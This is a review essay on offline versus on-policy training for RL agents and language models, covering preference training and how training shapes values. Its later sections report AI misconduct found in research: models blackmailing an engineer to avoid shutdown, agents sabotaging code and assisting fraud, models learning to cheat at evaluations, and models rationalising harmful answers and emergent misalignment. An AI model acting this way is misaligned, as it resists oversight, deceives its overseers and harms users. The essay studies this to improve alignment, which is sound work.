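The last cause is the way neural networks extrapolate. A network uses many of the same weights to estimate the results of jumping and ducking, so training on jumping can also change its estimate for ducking. This wouldn't happen if the agent kept its estimates as separate entries in a table. To test this cause, the researchers gave the passive agent some of the active agent's layers and let it train only the rest. The fewer layers it trained, the better it played, and when it trained only the last of the five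 layers, it matched the active agent. In simple control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks but larger for deeper ones.

This also helps explain why extra training on the same data made the passive agent play worse. Each update improves the estimates for common actions but may shift those for rare ones, and no new experience corrects the shift. Since the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, overrating a single rare action is enough to spoil its play. When the copy trained on the total rewards from recorded games, its prediction error on those games fell even as its scores collapsed, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the prediction error alone.

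### A little experience of its own

Ostrovski and colleagues then let the passive agent play too and added that experience to its training data. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from the agent's own play, and disappeared when half did. Some of the benefit may have come from variety, because the passive agent was now learning from two players instead of one. Adding a third agent's data instead of the passive agent's own would show how much of the benefit depends on learning from its own experience.

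In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer kind of agent, which learns a *world model* that predicts what will happen after each action, then practises on its predictions. Across 31 simulated robot and game tasks, agents that learned only from another agent's record usually did worse than agents that gathered their own experience. In one maze, the active agent took a route through places that appeared a median of 650 times in its data. The passive agent, trained on the same samples in the same order, wandered through places with a median of only 37 visits, where its world model was less reliable.

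A passive agent generally did as well as the active one when about 10% of its experience was its own. It needed only 5.67% on average when it collected experience only after its world model had predicted its own runs much less accurately than the stored ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents trained only on the later, more skilful half of the active agent's experience did worse than agents trained on all of it. Data from another agent, rewarded for exploring, helped the learner a great deal. On the hardest tasks, the best data came from an agent rewarded for both exploring and succeeding. Varied data can therefore make up for much of a learner's lack of personal experience.

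Researchers now often combine stored data with a little interaction. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained purely offline can perform arbitrarily poorly in the real environment, and proposes a way to choose among several such policies while improving them through limited practice. Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati (2026) analyze this approach theoretically in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Under their assumptions, a learner that starts with stored data can get within ε of the best policy with on the order of 1/ε² well-chosen new steps. Purely offline methods need on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 0.99, this extra factor is 100 million, though such formulas leave out constants and are a poor guide to actual savings.

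### How far stored data can go

A million steps is little data for an Atari game. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used records of 200 million frames for each of 60 games, including play from every stage of an agent's training. Its offline agents did well, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of the dataset explains why their own result differed. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one agent on varied but imperfect play from 40 games, and the agent reached superhuman scores in 40% of them. Ostrovski and colleagues had conjectured that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data unless the learner is strongly constrained, but large and varied datasets clearly make the problem much smaller in practice.

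More data is not always enough. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) collected up to a billion steps of data for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks and made sure the data covered what the agents needed to know. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, even with a network up to 35 times larger. Bootstrapping was a large part of the problem, because errors in the estimates accumulate over a long series of steps. Ostrovski and colleagues had found only a minor role for bootstrapping, but gaps in their data did more damage. Park and colleagues got much better results, without any interaction, by having agents estimate rewards over several steps at a time.

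An agent can get responsive feedback even from a fixed dataset. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing *Minecraft*, without letting it learn from the game itself. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings and then practised inside it. The world model responded to Dreamer 4's own actions, so the feedback was contingent and the practice was on-policy. In hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent that copied the players with the help of a large pretrained model. It found diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7% of the games. But the world model can be wrong about actions that the recorded players rarely tried, and so can the feedback it gives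 on them.

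## Is a fixed preference dataset worse than feedback on the model's own answers?

An Atari agent gets its score from the game, but a language model learning to be helpful has only people's opinions about which answers are better, and developers usually collect those opinions once. *Offline* preference training uses the stored comparisons directly, while *online* preference training uses them to build a scoring system, such as a reward model, to score the language model's new answers.

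It isn't obvious that online training should work better, because the judge learned about people's preferences only from the same stored comparisons and so gives the model no new human opinions.

### How a comparison changes the model

The best-known way to train on comparisons is direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose a person preferred answer *w* to answer *l*. Let π be an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ its probability under the starting model. DPO depends on a single quantity, the margin:

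*m* = log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]

The first term measures how much more likely the preferred answer, *w*, has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer, *l*. The margin starts at zero and grows as *w* becomes more likely relative to *l*.

The DPO loss is −log σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. DPO treats σ(β*m*) as the model's implied estimate of the probability that a person would prefer *w*, so the loss is large when that estimate is low. A closely related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss (*m* − 1/(2β))², which pulls the margin towards 1/(2β). In both methods, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

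Suppose the starting model gives *w* a probability of 2% and *l* a probability of 4%, and training changes the probabilities to 3% and 2%. Real answers are far less likely than this, but only the ratios matter. The preferred answer is now 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, so *m* = log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640, and the IPO loss falls from 25 to 15.2.

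But suppose training cuts *w* to 1% and *l* to 0.67%. The margin is again about 1.1 and both losses are the same as before, although the model is now less likely to write the answer the person preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has compared with these two.

The formula is the same whether *w* and *l* come from a stored dataset, as in offline training, or from the current model, as in online training.

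### Online and offline training compared

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used this fact to run a controlled comparison. They trained models with the IPO loss on four public datasets covering summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies, and chatbot answers that people had compared side by side on the website Chat Arena.

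New human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on people's original choices and treated its labels as the truth. They used this "golden" judge to relabel all the stored pairs. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, the researchers trained a smaller judge on the same pairs and used it to score the new answers. They then evaluated every trained model by how often the golden judge rated its answers above those of a fixed opponent.

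Tang and colleagues plotted these win rates against KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved the model. In both kinds of training, the win rate rose at first and then fell as KL divergence increased. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena.

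Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training did worse, because the researchers tried several settings for it and only one for online training. However, the golden judge is only a stand-in for people, so strictly the result shows only which models the judge rates higher.

### Replaying a model's own history

Tang and colleagues then adapted the yoked design of the Atari experiments. They saved every answer and verdict from an online run and used them to train a second model offline. Both models started with the same weights, unlike the two Atari networks.

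When the second model received the saved data in their original order, it learned almost exactly as the first had. For much of the run, statistics such as the loss differed between the models by no more than about 0.1%, and the finished models performed about equally well. Any remaining difference probably came from tiny numerical variations in the hardware. But losing just one or two batches of data could make the learning curves diverge drastically.

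A fixed script worked as well as live feedback because at each step it contained the answers the model would have written. But a developer can't produce such a script without first doing the online training.

The researchers next shuffled the saved data, so the model saw the same answers with the same verdicts in a random order. Most of the advantage of online training disappeared, though on Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm that the researchers could detect, so the answers need only be roughly current.

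The shuffled data covered exactly the same range of answers as the online run, so wider coverage alone cannot explain why online training did better with this loss.

### Why better answers did not help

Shuffling moves some of the weak answers from early in the run to late in training, so perhaps the model just needed better examples. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both answers to each prompt, and the golden judge picked the better one. Offline training on these high-quality pairs improved the starting model only slightly.

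A comparison between two excellent answers may do little to correct the answers that a weaker model actually writes. Similarly, a beginner at tennis gains little from hearing which of two professional serves was better, because she can't yet produce either.

Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model or something very like it. The original datasets were hard to beat because the starting model had learned by imitating their answers, so the data was already close to what it would write. Making the two answers in a pair more different did not help by itself. Data close to the starting model presumably helps most at the beginning, because the model moves away from its data as it learns.

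The offline models learned from the stored pairs to pick out the preferred answer about 60% to 70% of the time. The online models did no better than chance, yet they wrote better answers. The stored preferred answers also became less likely during training, most sharply in the offline runs, as in the example where both probabilities fell. Learning to tell good answers from bad ones evidently doesn't ensure that a model will write good ones.

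The gap between offline and online training depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the better answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger models also got more out of shuffled data on two of the three tasks tested at larger sizes, though ordinary offline data caught up more slowly. All the models were small by present standards, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

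### The judge goes out of date

The smaller judge in the online runs became less accurate as training went on. It had learned from the stored pairs, and the model's answers looked less and less like them. The judge still picked the preferred answer more reliably than the models in training did, but its growing errors may partly explain why the online win rates eventually fell.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more stored data may not solve this. A judge is a simplified copy of human preferences and can't match them everywhere. Training makes it as accurate as possible on the starting model's answers, but the most accurate judge for those answers is generally not the most accurate for later ones, so even unlimited comparisons between early answers would leave this gap.

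Their remedy is to retrain the judge from time to time on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the model now writes. If the model has become twice as likely to write each answer in a pair, the pair counts four times as much. This improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new human judgments.

Reweighting works only as far as the stored answers still overlap with the new ones. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run in which the average ratio between an answer's new probability and its original one exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. A 200-token answer reaches that ratio if each token becomes just 13% more likely. At such ratios, a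 few stored pairs could dominate the judge's retraining.

Developers more often rely on the KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to those the judge was trained on. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that this limits the drift but does not fix an outdated judge. The problem also affects newer systems. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models' win rates on a chat benchmark fell by 8 to 9 points between the second and fifth passes of training. The models kept improving when a controller intervened each time training began to rely too heavily on one part of the judge's score.

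A judge doesn't always become less reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge marked 25,600 answers from a small language model over 100 training steps. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model did not learn to get undeserved marks. The researchers could check the judge because the questions had answer keys, which the judge was not shown. But 100 steps is a short run, and a judge of tact or honesty could not be checked this way because those qualities have no answer key.

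Online preference training is therefore responsive only in a limited way. The model gets feedback that depends on its own current answers, but the judge's standard was set before training began. If the model produces a new kind of flattery that no stored comparison covers, the judge may well reward it, with no teacher there to notice the mistake.

Some newer methods update the judge as well. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a move towards training the judge and the model together, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggests that online training with a weak judge may work poorly unless the judge is updated as the model changes. But a judge that learns from new answers that no one has marked can become more consistent while remaining wrong about what people want.

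### How recent must the answers be?

In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the stored answers differed from the online ones in both which models wrote them and how old they were. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of age. In every run, they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers it had written itself. In the offline run, the starting version of the model wrote all the answers. In the other runs, the researchers replaced the version writing the answers with the current one after a set number of training steps.

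They trained separate models for chat and mathematics. An existing reward model judged the chat answers, and an automatic check marked the final answers in mathematics. The chat column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a standard comparison model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Chat win rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
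| Offline | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Writer updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Writer updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Offline training achieved roughly half the improvement of fully online training. Updating the answer-writing model every ten steps achieved nearly all of it, and in mathematics even an update every 100 steps was enough, with an accuracy of 58.9%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. It also shows that a model's own answers can become poor training data once the model has changed.

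Even supervised fine-tuning, which usually relies on a fixed set of answers, can use answers the model has just produced. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, had a model answer mathematics questions, kept only the answers that were correct and reasonably short, and trained the model to imitate them. The smaller of their two models cut its average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers instead collected each batch of the larger model's answers in advance and used it for the equivalent of 50 steps, the answers became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

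Fifty steps was too long here, yet 100 steps did no harm in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. One possible reason is that DPO compares the model with an earlier version of itself, which limits how far it moves, whereas the fine-tuning method no longer included this restraint. The models and goals also differed, so there is probably no single answer to how recent the data must be.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory of why feedback on a model's current answers helps. As a model improves, more of its answers resemble those an ideal model would write, so each new round of comparisons is more informative than the last. Under their assumptions, online training needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) to get within an error ε of the ideal, while a learner limited to the starting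 model's answers needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. If ε is 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000, though the formulas leave out constants.

The theory assumes that the judge's verdicts always follow people's true preferences. But the judges in real online training are imperfect and can get worse, so the training may quickly move the model towards the wrong target.

### The case for stored data

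Kim and colleagues also prove that a model can get close to the ideal in just two rounds if the developer chooses carefully enough which answers to compare, partly before training starts. In their theory, offline training is at a disadvantage because it uses only what the starting model happens to write, and a well-designed dataset can avoid much of that disadvantage.

Stored data can also include answers that a model would almost never write on its own. The survey by Zhao and colleagues treats this as the main strength of off-policy training, whereas on-policy training is better at correcting what the model already does. A model learns little from online training when all its attempts are equally good or bad. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so they gave the model almost no signal. Similarly, a judge could not reward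 a model for admitting uncertainty if the model never did so, but a few written examples could supply such admissions.

Many methods used in practice fall between offline and online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes one in which the model writes a batch of answers before training and developers mix them with older data. This avoids consulting a judge throughout training, which can be expensive.

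*OffSeeker* (2026) defends offline training for agents that carry out research tasks, where each live attempt is costly. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent made several attempts at each task. The researchers paired its two best attempts with its two worst, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained the agent on about 21,000 of them without further interaction. Although the training was offline, the agent learned from its own recent attempts, the kind of stored data that Tang and colleagues found most useful.

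Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that researchers may be blaming fixed datasets for problems caused by the loss function. Most comparisons of online and offline training have used DPO or a similar loss. Moving the model away from its starting point can nearly always lower these losses further, even on prompts it already answers perfectly. Hu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if training with these losses improves the model on prompts it answers badly, it must also make the model worse on some prompts it answers well.

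Their alternative loss avoids this problem in theory. On the chat benchmark that Lanchantin and colleagues used, its win rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO, when both methods trained offline. But Hu and colleagues did not test it against online training, so it is possible rather than likely that a better loss would close the gap.

People change their minds, and no loss computed from a fixed dataset can fully correct for that. *Controllable AI* describes experiments in which standard DPO got worse because preferences shifted over time. Giving less weight to older comparisons helped, but that still requires continually collecting new ones.

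### Better answers are not yet values

The advantage of online training is mostly in the skills of writing good summaries, helpful replies and correct solutions. Harmlessness, the closest thing to a value in these experiments, was one of the two areas where that advantage was smaller.

Even a large lead there would have been hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues drew all their prompts from the training data, so they did not test whether the models stayed harmless in unfamiliar situations. They also did not put the models under pressure or train them afterwards on something else, which can make a model forget what it learned. A model could score well by learning which replies to these prompts the judge rates highly, without acquiring a general disposition to avoid harm.

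There is also some evidence that online training can instil unwanted habits. The judge in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments favoured long answers, and the models' answers generally grew longer during online training, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Training on chat alone also cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%. The effects of feedback on the model's own answers depended heavily on what the judge rewarded and the choice of training tasks.

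## Which training gives a language model lasting values?

A language model can pick up opinions from answers that someone else wrote. To see when this happens, Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of several models at intervals during training and asked every copy the same 550 questions.

The questions cover 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each. They are based on prompts from people in 75 countries, and the researchers kept only those that call for a judgement, such as "Should we stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current rate of immigration. Each copy answered every question five times. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The average of these probabilities is the copy's *stance* on the topic, and a change in stance during training is a *value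 drift*. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

### Imitation sets the stances

Bhatia and colleagues started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that another OpenAI model generated from a small set of human-written examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions.

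WildChat and Alpaca both changed the models' opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral response by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral response by only 0.01, but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The models' new stances resembled those in the data. Among the conversations most relevant to the questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

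Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. They applied supervised fine-tuning to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both sets of models scored about the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at a programming task. The researchers don't extend the claim to other companies' models. The comparison shows that Google's reinforcement learning mostly didn't change the models' conduct, but a different kind of reinforcement learning might.

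The Llama and Qwen models acquired consistent stances by imitating a fixed file of WildChat conversations, without responsive feedback on their own behaviour. This is evidence against the view that models can acquire values only through such feedback. Responsive training may still have produced the values in WildChat, since OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-3.5.

### What preference training adds

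Bhatia and colleagues then gave the models preference training on two popular datasets, using three methods. DPO and the related method SimPO trained offline on the stored pairs. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a reward model, so it is the only one of the three with responsive feedback.

The models' stances mostly changed little, whichever method the researchers used. Exceptions included one comparison in which support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. But the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so they provided little training signal for changing the models' stances.

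To widen the gap, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it, so that they could mark either as preferred. DPO then raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, and its opposition by 0.46 when the opposing answers were. On abortion the changes were 0.84 and 0.90, so stored comparisons can evidently push a model strongly in either direction.

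SimPO raised support for immigration by only 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the data favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition by just 0.08. The methods' training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that responsive feedback is too weak to change values, or that it protects them. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two methods. PPO also included a KL penalty, and stances changed more when the researchers weakened it.

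PPO's effect also depended on the starting model. In the Llama model that had imitated Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42, compared with 0.11 for DPO. The paper lists identical changes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may be unreliable. The starting model may have mattered because the WildChat-trained model usually stayed neutral, which left the reward model with few opinionated answers to reward.

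Stances are a limited measure of values, because a model can express support for immigration without giving anything up. Some of the neutrality may not have been a value either. The researchers examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions. A model that imitates these refusals may learn to avoid a subject without learning to weigh both sides.

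### Fixed texts that teach character

Tests of how models act when tempted provide stronger evidence. Researchers had earlier placed models in fictional situations where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

The researchers began with about 10,000 stored examples in which Claude faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Training on these examples reduced misconduct in three tests from 22% to only 15%. The researchers then generated new examples while instructing Claude to think carefully about its principles, and removed the instruction before training. Claude behaved well in both sets, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice in the second. Training on the second set reduced misconduct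 to about 3%.

Claude wrote both sets of answers, so the difference came from their content rather than their author. The result fits Hoffman's view that children learn moral rules best when someone explains them, and here the explanations were scripted.

The most efficient dataset contained conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself was tempted. Advising a user is quite unlike being tempted, so the model probably learned something more general than how to pass the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, a document describing the character Anthropic wants it to have, the misconduct rate was 19%.

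Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea in pretraining, the first stage of training, with a written constitution of the values that the text should affirm.

A model could memorise a constitution without adopting its values, so it is useful to check whether its short factual answers, longer open-ended answers and conduct are consistent. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave open-ended answers closer to it and blackmailed less. But their answers still differed depending on whether a question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model, also showed this difference.

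The benefits of the documents survived reinforcement learning, and the models' conduct improved further. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it trained the models towards the same conduct as the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts as their stored examples had similar effects, but they give no figures, so the experiments don't show which method produces the more durable value.

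Success in these tests does not mean that the wider problem is solved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures by leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Fixed data can also teach traits that developers don't want. In a follow-up to the Gemini work, Google DeepMind researchers report that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

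### A few contrary examples

A value that a model learns from documents can be easy to dislodge. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented shipping business in which a model chooses a ship for each trade route. Some models trained on roughly 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained to imitate 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

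When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, models that had read the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the example decisions (2%) favoured profit over the charter. The less desirable motive was fragile too. In models that had read about maximising profit, a few examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

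In conversation, both groups of charter-trained models knew the rules and said about equally often that they preferred following them to making a profit. Asking the models about their views would not have revealed that the two groups behaved differently.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep following the charter as the disadvantages of doing so increased. Models without the contrary examples kept following it, while those with the contrary examples followed it less and less. This is closer to a test of values than most conversational challenges are. For instance, the earlier study that repeatedly challenged models in conversation tested factual beliefs, and it did not compare responsive with fixed training.

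Baines and colleagues made a similar comparison. They gave a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model the charter documents, then trained it on the ambiguous decisions in one of two ways. After learning to imitate stored decisions, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model that had read unrelated documents. After reinforcement learning on its own decisions, without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit.

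When the models could reason in writing, the charter documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. A model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and still chose the more profitable option.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether responsive feedback helps a model act on a value, and fixed examples did better. It isn't clear why, since the reward and the examples were equally ambiguous between the two motives. The test involved only one model and an imaginary trade, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback on a model's own behaviour generally strengthens its values.

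### Learning without forgetting

Responsive training seems to preserve more of what a model has already learned than scripted training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Some copies imitated stored answers, while others used reinforcement learning on their own answers, with a reward only for success. Tests on unrelated tasks showed that, at similar levels of success on the new task, the copies trained with reinforcement learning had kept far more of their earlier abilities. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

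Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are right. Reinforcement learning makes the right answers more common, and if it keeps the ratio between them, the model ends up giving B 75% of the time and C 25%. Training on a stored dataset in which the answer is always C teaches the model to give C every time. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits, after reinforcement learning and log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, after training on the stored dataset.

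Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, simple reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model in this sense. The model is trained only on answers it already gives, so training doesn't push it towards a more distant solution.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small neural network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, and in the language models a similar measure accounted for 71%. The best predictor was the divergence of the old model from the new, but the direction used in the example above did nearly as well in the small network, at 93%. Changes in the network's weights were much poorer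 predictors.

Responsive feedback was not essential. The digit task was simple enough that researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to what the network already did. A network trained on these fixed labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning preserved as much as reinforcement learning itself. Stored data can work very well if it stays close to what the learner already does, but it is hard to know which data qualify without first getting answers from the model.

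Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage across two families of language models. The table shows their results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained either by imitating a larger model's correct answers or by reinforcement learning on its own answers. Losses are average declines on other tasks, in percentage points, and the negative losses are slight improvements.

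| New task | Gain from imitation | Loss elsewhere | Gain from reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Two of the other tasks tested safe behaviour, which makes this experiment somewhat more relevant to values than one about skills alone. But the table averages their scores with those for mathematics and other abilities, so it does not show how much of the loss was in safety.

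Chen and colleagues also tested how current a model's own answers need to be. When the model imitated correct answers written by its starting version, it still forgot a great deal. When it wrote new answers before each pass through the training prompts, it forgot little or nothing, and it learned the new task about as well as it did by imitating the larger model, or better. Roughly on-policy data can therefore be enough, as it was in preference training.

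The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. They suggest instead that imitation moves probability from old answers to new ones, while reinforcement learning shifts only the part of the model's behaviour nearest to the new task. A simple simulation supports this when the model's behaviour has two separate peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. With only one peak, imitation caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Real language models have many abilities, so the two-peak version is probably the better comparison.

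Less forgetting helps only if the model already has good values. A model that flatters its users will probably keep flattering them after it learns arithmetic from its own answers.

### When the reward opposes the value

On-policy training does not protect a value that the reward penalises. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model lacked the last two preferences, so they were easy to track. The researchers taught the rules with synthetic documents, then stored examples, then reinforcement learning.

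The researchers next rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model, without the constitution, gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. Models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the original model. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts kept the figure to 65%.

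The constitution slowed the change, but apparently not because of its rule against harm, since a constitution without that rule slowed it about as much. The models also hadn't simply forgotten their rules, since before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers.

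Some of the taught character survived in other areas. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in programming environments that rewarded cheating. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat at programming, but they cheated only about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the training environments. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, while the preference for America often faded, even when later training did not oppose it.

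Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, one explained that the model must follow them because they are in its constitution, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The choice of version made little difference to the models' behavior before or after the opposing rewards.

That seems to conflict with Anthropic's success in teaching reasons, but the experiments differed. Anthropic's examples worked through the ethics of particular situations, whereas the American constitution justified avoiding harm on the grounds that people need to trust American AI. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one small model on each constitution. And Anthropic mainly measured whether good conduct spread to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues measured whether it withstood rewards for bad conduct. Teaching reasons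 might help good conduct spread without helping it much to withstand those rewards.

Responsive training can also produce lasting values, though it can strengthen or weaken a value depending on what it rewards. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jagadeesh and others in which models that learned beneficial traits through reinforcement learning resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline that used the same amount of computing.

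### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Later training can also change values that seem unrelated to it. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit Betley and colleagues with first demonstrating it in 2025. For instance, a model that learns from stored examples to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

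This may be because a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites evidence that broad misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment confined to the training subject. A model may need to change less to become careless about harm in general than to become careless only about code.

Feedback on a model's own answers can also make it broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow area. Because a reward carries so little information, the model was probably drawing on a pattern of bad conduct it had already learned. Misalignment was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also received safety training. The researchers suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters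 more in on-policy training than in imitation, which would fit the evidence on forgetting.

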